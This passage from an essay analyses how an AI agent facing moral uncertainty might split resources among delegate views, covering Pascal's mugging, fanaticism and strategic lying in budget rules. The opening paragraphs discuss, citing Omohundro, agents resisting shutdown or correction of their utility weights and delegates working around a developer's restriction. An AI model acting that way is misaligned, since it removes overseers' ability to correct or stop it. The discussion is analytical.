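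Some views might also value the parliament for its own sake. If a view holds that an agent should consult every outlook the agent finds plausible, and values this at more than 0.36 of its own units, its delegate will reject the fair successor. A view with absolute prohibitions has a different reason to refuse. One commenter in the *Polymath-style attack* thread pointed out that a finite utility function can't represent someone who won't tell one lie even to avoid telling ten later. Another suggested scoring whole courses of action as 1 if acceptable and 0 if unacceptable. A weighted sum could use those scores, but it would override the prohibition whenever the other views had enough at stake.

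The people responsible for the agent have reasons to object even if every delegate consents. Omohundro argues that a chess robot would resist being unplugged, since an unplugged robot wins no games, and that an agent would resist changes to its utility function for a similar reason. A successor with fixed weights would treat a developer's correction of those weights as a loss. In a parliament, a correction that moves seats from the human delegate to the animal delegate gives the animal delegate a reason to welcome it. This doesn't help with shutdown, which could take away every delegate's influence.

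A developer can therefore keep the decision about successors and let the delegates only make recommendations. Omohundro thinks it is hopeless to try to stop intelligent systems from improving themselves, but how hard the delegates would work to get around the restriction should depend on what they stand to gain. If they can make binding agreements about whole plans inside the parliament, they can already get the 4 that the fair successor offers, so only a delegate that hopes to exclude the others still stands to gain from a replacement.

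## Can claims of enormous stakes exploit a single maximizer?

Suppose the delegates build a fair successor that maximizes one weighted sum. The money pumps in earlier sections don't work on it, but someone who claims a large enough benefit may still be able to get its whole budget.

### Smaller and smaller animals

Suppose the agent has a budget of 100, and five charities ask for it. The credences below reflect doubts about both whether the animals feel anything and whether animals matter at all. All the figures are invented.

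| Who the charity helps | Credence that helping them does any good | Good per unit of money if it does | Expected good per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Shrimp | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Insects | 1% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Nematodes (tiny worms) | 0.1% | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Even smaller animals that only the charity has reported | 0.01% | 1 trillion | 100 million |

The agent gives all 100 to the last charity, although it is 99.99% sure that this does no good. From each row to the next, the stakes rise by a factor of 1,000 but the credence falls only by a factor of 10, so the expected good rises by a factor of 100. If the agent's credences keep following this pattern, a sixth charity can take the whole budget by reporting even smaller animals. The agent is safe from such claims only if its credence falls at least as fast as the stakes rise.

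The problem extends beyond animals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention someone who is almost sure that holidays are harmless but decides never to take one again, because they think there is a slight chance that taking one is as bad as walking past a drowning child.

### The mugger in the alley

Bostrom (2009) tells the best-known story of this kind in *Pascal's mugging*, a name he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him with magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magical powers and will keep any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. Once the mugger knows these numbers, he offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ = 100 days, which exceeds the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

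The mugger asks for the credence before choosing the promise, and so can calculate how large the promise must be. Anyone could do the same calculation for an AI agent that published its credences and its decision rule.

Pascal has bought a gamble that he thinks has a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. If he paid every day for 80 years, and each promise had an independent chance of being kept, he would have about 3 chances in a trillion of ever collecting. He would almost certainly die poor, but this isn't a money pump, because he wouldn't have accepted a sure loss as the voting agent did. So the usual coherence arguments give him no reason to change his preferences, and an agent that stopped splitting its resources to escape money pumps could still lose everything this way.

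### A loss that is certain

Agents whose values are unbounded, meaning that there is no limit to how good a finite outcome can be, face a stronger charge. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who values every extra dollar equally. She owns a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. A version that pays nothing if the first heads comes after n tosses is worth n dollars on average. The full gamble is better than every such version, so Lin values it above any finite sum, even though its payout is always finite.

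1. A stranger offers to swap his own St Petersburg ticket for Lin's and add $100. The return trip to his house costs $50.
2. Lin thinks the swap is worth the fare, so she goes.
3. At his door, she learns that his ticket has just paid $16. Her own ticket is still undecided and so worth more to her than $116. She keeps it and goes home.

Lin's $50 loss is a sure loss because she would have made the same choice whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, and she could have kept both her ticket and the $50 by staying at home.

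Looking ahead would protect Lin here, but not in a variant where the stranger will visit her, tell her what her own ticket paid, and then offer his for $100. She foresees that she will accept, so she would now rather pay $50 to prevent the visit, even though she could let him come and refuse to trade. She could also make a plan and stick to it, but Russell and Isaacs call this "giving up" because she would then use decision theory for only one special decision.

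Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to the infinite version of a principle. The principle says that if an agent would prefer one option to another whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, it should prefer that option before it knows the answer. Expected-utility theory already requires this for questions with finitely many possible answers, and they extend it to questions with infinitely many. Lin can't satisfy the extended principle. It requires her to prefer each ticket to the other, because she would prefer her own if she learned what the stranger's pays, whatever the amount, and would prefer his if she learned what her own pays.

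The main reason for an agent to give up bargaining was that bargaining could lead it to follow plans that are sure to turn out worse. The same reason counts against a maximizer with unbounded values. Some philosophers reply that each choice should be judged on its own, so a bad series of choices needn't be irrational. But as Russell and Isaacs point out, that defense would also apply to agents that violate the ordinary, finite principle, including some that bargain.

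A trader could also keep Lin trading forever. Each time her ticket paid out, she would give up the winnings and any fee she could afford for a new ticket. James, the donor who used the Nash product, kept paying for new coin tosses in much the same way. This endless series of trades proves less than the trip to the stranger's house, because wherever Lin stops, she would have done better to continue. The trip involves only two choices, and no available plan is better than staying at home.

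Nobody could really honour a St Petersburg ticket. A seller who could pay for at most 40 tosses, or about $1.1 trillion, would be offering something worth only $40. But this limit barely protects the agent, which needs only a little credence that the full gamble is real. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that such an agent will probably prefer any chance of such a gamble, however small, to any certain finite good. They reach a similar conclusion about infinite payoffs. In one of their examples, our descendants could build an extremely good society, but instead spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, even though they are almost certain that infinite value is impossible.

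### Three bad options

Fanaticism might be worth accepting if the alternatives were worse. Beckstead and Thomas begin with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by 10 and cuts the probability by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. Each swap seems good, but together they replace a sure year of life with almost certain death.

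Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory about how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three properties:

- Fanaticism, which they call recklessness: for any finite payoff and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite payoff such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the first payoff for sure.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" drop in probability, there is some finite payoff and some slight drop in its probability that no finite increase in the payoff can make up for.
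- Non-transitivity: some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof works like the devil's swaps. If a theory isn't timid, a larger payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. A finite number of these drops can take us from certainty to any probability above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is fanatical.

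Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* takes the first option. Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse any of the three, but much of their paper supports Wilkinson's position by showing the problems with timidity. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance that a machine will save 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to improve the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives, except that 1% of the time it partly fails and saves only 999. With a second improvement, it saves 100,000 lives when it works and 998 when it partly fails. Each improvement looks clearly worthwhile. After 1,000 of them, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives when it works and none when it fails. A timid theory can imply that this machine is no better than the original, because its chance of saving anyone is 9.9% instead of 10%. A theory that implies this must reject at least one of the improvements.

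Russell and Isaacs argue against Lin but admit that they aren't sure what to think. They discuss a Methuselah who would take any chance of a longer life, however small, over a dollar, as long as the promised life was long enough. His preferences seem sensible, but they are unbounded. Russell and Isaacs find such cases most persuasive in choices about saving large numbers of people from harm. The shrimp argument also gets its force from the large numbers that could be saved from harm.

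Problems with infinity are not unique to maximizers either. In worlds with infinitely many people, the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall can conflict with the principle that what is sure to turn out better is better on balance. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell, 2024) shows that many theories besides utilitarianism and expected value face this conflict.

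### One unbounded view is enough

Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent can't avoid fanaticism by having very little credence in fanatical views if it meets the version of Harsanyi's premises that gives every view a positive weight. If one view's values have no upper limit, the weighted sum has none either.

For example, suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.9999 to a view on which the best and worst outcomes are 1 point apart, and the remaining 0.0001 to a view on which each happy life adds 1 point. A mugger has one chance in 10¹⁶ of keeping his promise. He can get the agent to accept the worst outcome on the first view by promising about 10²⁰ happy lives, since 0.0001 × 10²⁰ / 10¹⁶ = 1. If the agent makes the second view's weight a million times smaller, the mugger has to promise 10²⁶ lives instead. He doesn't need to know the agent's exchange rate, because he can promise far more lives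 than necessary.

So disagreement about how to compare moral views doesn't protect a maximizer from fanaticism. The choice of scale determined who got the money in the shrimp case, but here every positive weight gives the same result once the promise is large enough.

### Believing large claims less

The most natural fix is to be more sceptical of larger promises. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that Bostrom's Pascal does this at first. Pascal thinks the mugger might repay 100 livres but is much less likely to repay 20,000, and the mugger doesn't object. Pascal's mistake is to later give the same credence to every promise the mugger could make. If his credence had kept falling in proportion to the size of the promise, a bigger promise wouldn't have helped the mugger.

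Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which lowers the credence in a claim that one person can affect a vast number of others. The Wikipedia article *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's objection that this could penalize even claims probable enough to deserve attention.

Scepticism breaks none of the four axioms, since they don't restrict what the agent believes. It also works well against the last charity in the table, whose animals nobody else has seen. But it does little against claims about nematodes. Biologists can estimate how many nematodes there are, so a penalty large enough to keep them from dominating the budget would have to lower the probability that they are sentient, and the size of their population isn't evidence against that. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* raises a similar problem with an ordinary purchase in a pub. Its mugger appeals to plausible facts about the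 long-term future and to realistic, though extremely small, chances that everyday actions affect it.

The agent could also allow for its own mistakes. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to remember that he may be wrong about his expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would help him plan against future muggings. Such a plan protects the agent only if the agent keeps to it when the next mugger makes a better offer.

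### Ignoring small chances

An agent could ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas call the common version of this rule fatally flawed, because if outcomes are described in enough detail, each one falls below the threshold and the agent would have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the extreme ends of a gamble's possible results, except when breaking ties.

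Either version violates independence. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and the agent can choose between these two projects:

- Project X has a 1.5% chance of helping a million shrimp.
- Project Y helps 1,000 shrimp for sure.

The agent prefers X, which helps 15,000 shrimp on average. Now suppose it will have this choice only if a fair coin lands heads. Before the toss, X offers a 0.75% chance of helping a million shrimp, which the agent ignores, and Y offers a 50% chance of helping 1,000, so the agent prefers Y. If it doesn't look ahead, a trader can charge it a fee before the toss to commit to Y and, if the coin lands heads, another fee to cancel the commitment. The agent gains nothing from these fees however the coin lands, so ignoring small chances to avoid the mugger has exposed it to a money pump.

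The threshold doesn't end fanaticism either. With a threshold of 0.05%, the agent in the table ignores the last charity and gives everything to nematodes. Beckstead and Thomas add that when two almost equal chances fall on either side of a threshold, the agent prefers the slightly higher chance of creating one life to the slightly lower chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives.

### Limiting value

A limit on how good outcomes can be fixes more of the formal problems. Suppose the agent's utility is S / (S + 1,000), where S is the total amount of good in the world, and S starts at zero. Utility then approaches 1 but never reaches it. With the budget of 100:

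- People: 100 / 1,100 = 0.091
- Shrimp: 0.1 × (100,000 / 101,000) = 0.099
- Insects: just under 0.01

The agent helps shrimp. No charity with a credence below about 9% could compete with the one that helps people. The agent satisfies all four axioms, and nobody can offer it a gamble it values above every finite outcome, so Lin's problem doesn't arise.

The main drawback is that the agent's choices depend on what has happened elsewhere. If a distant galaxy already contains a million units of good, S starts at a million, and the same calculation favours insects over shrimp. If the galaxy contains 10 billion, the calculation favours nematodes. The agent can't affect that galaxy, and the charities are the same in each case. Someone who wants money for nematodes could therefore argue that the universe is already very good, instead of exaggerating the number of nematodes.

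Beckstead and Thomas describe a related weakness, which is that bounded agents also make long-shot bets. In their example, life in a society has nearly always been excellent, but historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. A bounded agent may choose an act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy is real over one that helps everyone if it isn't, because another benefit hardly matters in a world that is already so good.

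The limit can also conflict with unanimity. Suppose one project has an even chance of producing 10,000 units of good or none on both moral views, and another produces 1,000 for sure on both. If each delegate wants the most good on average, both prefer the gamble. Starting from zero, the agent scores the gamble at about 0.45 and the sure project at 0.5, so it overrules them and picks the sure project. It would respect unanimity if every delegate's own values were suitably bounded, but a delegate that cares about animal suffering is unlikely to agree that the trillionth injured shrimp matters less than the first. Beckstead and Thomas also find limits on badness especially implausible.

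The agent could instead limit how many points each moral view can add to the sum. If the limit is 1,000 points, a promise with one chance in 10¹⁶ of coming true adds at most 10⁻¹³ points for each view, however much the mugger promises. The agent still satisfies the four axioms as long as it doesn't reset the limits at each choice. With fixed limits, it still overrules the delegates in the example above, and someone has to choose the limits.

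### How much does splitting protect?

Splitting resources limits how much a view that claims enormous stakes can control, without capping the value that view can assign to outcomes. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is almost sure that she should give to the Against Malaria Foundation, but has a very small credence in a religion on which the Against Hell Foundation saves souls from eternal damnation. If a soul is worth enough on the religious view, maximizing expected choiceworthiness lets that view decide where she gives. In a market of delegates, the religious delegate controls only a share of the donor's resources equal to her credence in the religion, though a bargain can still favour that delegate if failing to agree would be terrible for the other delegates.

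In the five-charity case, suppose the agent has 90% credence in the humans-only view and 10% in the all-animals view. Under fixed shares, people get 90% of the budget. The all-animals delegate gives its 10% to the last charity, because it is also a single maximizer.

The agent can lose more than one view's share through the same weakness. Bostrom's mugger promises happy days of human life. If the humans-only delegate puts no limit on the value of such days, it will hand over its 90. A mugger who promises benefits to both people and animals can get all 100. Splitting resources therefore limits the loss to one view's share only when the other views reject the claim or limit their own values. The split protects an agent from claims that matter on one moral view, but not from extraordinary factual claims that matter on all of them. The Nash product has the same weakness because it uses ordinary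 expected values within each view.

Splitting also loses value, even when nobody is making wild claims. Delegates who refused to trade gave up 7.5 of a possible 97.5 units on the humans-only view, or about 8%. In the news example, the delegates' lottery was worth 3.64 instead of 4 on both views, a loss of 9%. A maximizer that believes the last charity's claim gives up 100% on the humans-only view. An AI agent that takes requests from the public should expect such claims often, since making them takes no effort, so the smaller, regular losses from splitting seem preferable. They may not be preferable for an agent that deals only with known charities and estimates it can check.

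The comparison also depends on which view is right. If nematodes do matter as much as assumed in the table, the agent that puts 90 into helping people gives up nearly all the good it could have done. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it isn't completely clear that fanaticism is objectionable. Kaczmarek and colleagues count resistance to fanaticism as a virtue of their market, but they agree that the question is open.

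## Can outsiders steer budgets by relabelling projects?

An outsider may be able to take money from an agent that splits its budget just by filing a project under a different heading, without promising trillions of happy lives.

Suppose the agent gives the human view and the animal view a budget of 100 each. The animal budget pays 20 for a charity's project to treat disease on chicken farms. The next year, the charity applies to the human budget instead and calls the project "food security". If the application succeeds, the animal budget has 20 free for other animal projects. A charity that helps people could likewise apply to the animal budget, for example by presenting a clinic for farm workers as "animal health".

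| | Animals get | People get |
|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 100 | 100 |
| 20-unit animal project moves to the human budget | 120 | 80 |
| 20-unit human project moves to the animal budget | 80 | 120 |
| Both projects move | 100 | 100 |

The second row is the same split the agent would choose if its credence in the animal view rose from 50% to 60%, but nobody has given it a moral argument.

A similar problem arises in public finance when money is fungible, meaning it can easily move from one use to another. If a foreign donor pays for a hospital that a government would have built anyway, the donor has in effect paid for whatever the government does with the money it saves. Earmarking, which reserves money for one purpose, has the same weakness. A city can earmark its parking fees for parks and then cut the parks' other funding by the same amount.

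The "food security" label gets a project funded when the budget is for a list of causes, but it shouldn't when a delegate judges the project by how much good it does on the human view. As with Sempere's last koala, the problem is that budgets are assigned to causes instead of moral views.

### Charging for effects

The agent could ignore labels and charge each budget according to what a project achieves. Suppose the chicken-farm project does 90% as much good for animals as the best animal charity and 20% as much for people as the best human charity. If the agent splits the project's cost of 20 in the ratio 90 to 20, the animal budget pays 16.4 and the human budget pays 3.6. The human budget then gets 4 units of good for 3.6, instead of the 20 it paid under the false label.

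The charity now has to misstate the project's effect instead of its label. If it convinces the agent that the project does 90% as much good for people too, each budget pays 10, and the human budget still loses 6 units of good. That is less than the 16 units it lost to relabelling, and the agent can check an estimate of the effect against results.

Letting the delegates trade wouldn't undo the relabelling. Once the animal budget is 120, giving back 20 would help people and hurt animals, so the animal delegate would refuse. Trade can recover money that the delegates waste, but here one side has gained at the other's expense.

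Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*, study people who pool their money for shared projects, and show that the Nash product produces fair charges by itself. Each person pays for a project in proportion to how much of their total benefit comes from it, so nobody pays for a project they consider worthless. With their example scaled up to two budgets of 100, and moral views in place of people, the values per unit of money are:

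| | Human view | Animal view |
|---|---|---|
| Joint project | 1 | 1 |
| Hen campaign | 0 | 3 |

The Nash product is largest when 150 goes to the joint project and 50 to the hen campaign. The animal view gets 150 units of good from each, so its budget pays 50 towards each. The human budget pays the remaining 100 of the joint project.

### Hiding what you like

These charges depend on what each delegate reports. Suppose the animal delegate falsely claims that the joint project is worthless. The rule then puts 100 into each project and charges the whole joint project to the human budget, even though the project also helps animals. Relabelling has much the same effect. By its true values, the animal view now gets 100 + 300 = 400 units instead of 300, while the human view drops from 150 to 100.

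Brandl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and cite Aanund Hylland's 1980 result that every efficient (Pareto optimal) rule is open to such lies unless one person dictates the outcome.

A related theorem covers the simpler case where voters only approve or disapprove of projects and want as much money as possible to go to those they approve. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, a talk on a result they published in 2021, give a short proof that assumes the rule treats all voters alike and all projects alike. In terms of moral views, take five equally credible views and four projects:

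- View 1 approves A.
- View 2 approves A and C.
- View 3 approves A and D.
- View 4 approves B and C.
- View 5 approves A and B.

1. Swapping B and C only swaps the roles of views 2 and 5, so B and C must get equal amounts. If every view must get something, these amounts can't be zero, because view 4 approves nothing else. Some money therefore goes to C, which view 5 doesn't want.
2. Now view 5 lies and says it approves B and D. Swapping C and D leaves the overall set of ballots unchanged, so C and D must get equal amounts.
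3. If C and D got any money, the rule could move C's money to A and D's money to B. View 1 would gain and, going by the ballots, no other view would lose. An efficient rule therefore gives C and D nothing.
4. All the money goes to A and B, which is exactly what view 5 wanted.

So no such rule can at once be efficient, give every view something and never reward lying. With at least six voters and four projects, the theorem holds even without assuming equal treatment. Brandl and colleagues found the proof by computer, and it works through 386 sets of ballots.

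Three well-known rules each lack one of the properties:

| Rule | Efficient | Gives every view something | Never rewards a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the most approved project | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each view's share goes to the most approved project on its own list | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | No |

The second rule resembles fixed shares with some coordination. With view 5's false ballot included, it gives A 60% of the money, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. The move in step 3 would improve on this split.

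None of this work is about moral uncertainty, so applying it to moral views is an inference. The theorem for approval ballots doesn't settle the case of two views, although the joint-project example shows that a view's delegate can benefit from lying under the Nash product even when there are only two. The inference seems safest for an organization whose staff speak for different views. Brandl and colleagues mention that Open Philanthropy asked academics for ways to combine its staff members' opinions. If a single program calculates every view's values itself, no separate delegate has a reason to lie, and the main danger is false information from outside.

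### How much can a lie gain?

In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) proved that under the Nash product, a voter who lies can at most double the benefit it would get by being honest. In the worst case, a voter who hides its support for a popular project raises the share of money spent on projects it likes from about half to all of it. The limit also holds for graded values, as long as returns are constant or diminishing. No efficient rule that meets a mild fairness condition and three basic technical ones has a lower limit. Under three other rules, the possible gain grows with the number of voters or projects. In their simulations of the Nash product, at least one voter could almost always gain by lying, but the gain was always small.

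The result gives each voter equal weight, whereas moral views usually have unequal credences. But we can treat a view with 30% credence as three identical voters out of ten. The limit should apply to that view too, because the result also shows that no group of voters can more than double every member's benefit by lying.

The limit offers less protection against lies told by outsiders. It restricts what a delegate can gain by lying about its own values, but not what a delegate can lose by believing a false claim. If a worthless charity convinces the animal delegate that donating to it is the best use of money, the animal view can lose everything. The other views still have some protection. An inequality in Aziz and colleagues' proof implies that, with two equally weighted views, each gets at least half of what it would get from controlling the whole budget, whatever the other reports.

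In *Coordinating Charitable Donations*, Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2023) propose a rule under which donors never gain by lying, even in groups, if they care only about the least-funded charity on their list. For example, one donor has $900 for charities A, B and C, and another has $100 for C and D. If each divides their money equally, C gets $350 and D gets $50. The rule sends all of the second donor's money to D, so A, B and C get $300 each and D gets $100. The rule is also efficient and spends each donor's money only on charities that donor supports. A delegate whose moral view requires every cause to reach some minimum might have values like these donors'. A utilitarian delegate wouldn't, because it would abandon the least-funded charity whenever another did more good.

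The conflict returns if delegates want the final split to be as close as possible to their own ideal split. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) proves that no rule is efficient, proportional and proof against lying when three or more delegates measure closeness by adding up the differences between the two splits.

Another remedy, which *Fair mixing* (2017) discusses for shared facilities, is to exclude people from projects they claim to dislike. Someone who pretends not to want a swimming pool then can't swim in it. This remedy has no obvious equivalent for moral views, because if the joint project helps hens, the animal view counts that as good even if its delegate denied caring about the project.

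### An application that nobody would fund

An outsider can also change the outcome by adding an option. Abdullah's grant applications, from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, show how. We saw earlier that adding a cruel rat study to the list can make cash transfers beat disease eradication. Here are the products of the two views' gains, with equal credences and each gain measured from that view's worst option on the list:

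| Project | All-species view | Humans-only view | Product without the rat study | Product with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 | not listed | 0 |

Without the rat study, the worst scores are 10 and 0, so disease eradication has a product of (15 − 10) × 9 = 45. With it, the all-species view's worst score falls to −50, so cash transfers have a product of 60 × 10 = 600 and disease eradication has 65 × 9 = 585.

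A charity that gives out cash could therefore win the grant by getting a friend to apply with a sufficiently cruel project. If Abdullah has to pick one whole project, any project that scores below −35 on the all-species view and at least 0 on the humans-only view will work. The threat to animals makes the result worse for animals, because increasing a gain from 60 to 65 is a proportionally smaller improvement than increasing one from 0 to 5.

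Disease eradication wins again if the disagreement point leaves out dominated options, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest. But the friend can evade this rule by making the study slightly more useful. If the study scores 10.1 on the humans-only view, it ranks first on that view and so is no longer dominated. The all-species view's worst score is then −50 again, and cash transfers win by 600 to 585.

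Letting each delegate control half the money if they disagree doesn't help against the improved study either. The humans-only delegate would spend its half on the rats, so disagreement is worth −15 on the all-species view and 5.05 on the humans-only view. Cash transfers then beat disease eradication, 124 to 119.

A fallback that the agent sets before applications arrive works better. Suppose the agent makes no grant if the delegates disagree, and this outcome is worth 0 on both views. Disease eradication then has a product of 15 × 9 = 135 and cash transfers have 100, whatever the friend submits. The friend's submissions no longer move the disagreement point, so Nash's axiom about irrelevant alternatives applies.

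### Is a single maximizer immune?

A single maximizer has no separate budgets, so outsiders gain nothing by moving a project from one heading to another. If the maximizer uses a fixed scale, adding the rat study to the list does not affect its choice either. When the table's points count equally on both views, disease eradication averages 12 and cash transfers average 10, with or without the study. But if the maximizer rescales each view to fit the list, adding the study can change its choice, as the earlier calculation for Abdullah showed.

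If the maximizer gets its values from staff or delegates, any of them can get ten times as much weight in the sum by multiplying all their reported values by ten. The Nash product is scale invariant, so this exaggeration doesn't change which option maximizes it. Approval ballots also prevent it, since voters can only say yes or no. But even with approval ballots, according to *Participatory Funding Coordination* (2021), people can gain by voting dishonestly under a rule that maximizes the sum if projects have fixed costs.

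Outsiders can also mislead the maximizer about the facts. Suppose it has 200 to spend, the best charity does 100 points of good per unit of money, and a rival does 50. If the rival convinces the maximizer that its own figure is 101, the rival gets the whole 200, which does 10,000 points of good instead of 20,000. Under fixed shares, a rival that fools one delegate gets only that delegate's 100. Outsiders therefore have more reason to spend money on misleading a maximizer.

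An agent with separate budgets has to check projects' labels as well as their estimates, unless it charges projects to budgets according to their effects. If most estimates can be verified, the maximizer is probably harder to steer than an agent with separate budgets. If the agent mostly relies on what applicants tell it, separate budgets at least limit how much an applicant can get with one successful lie.
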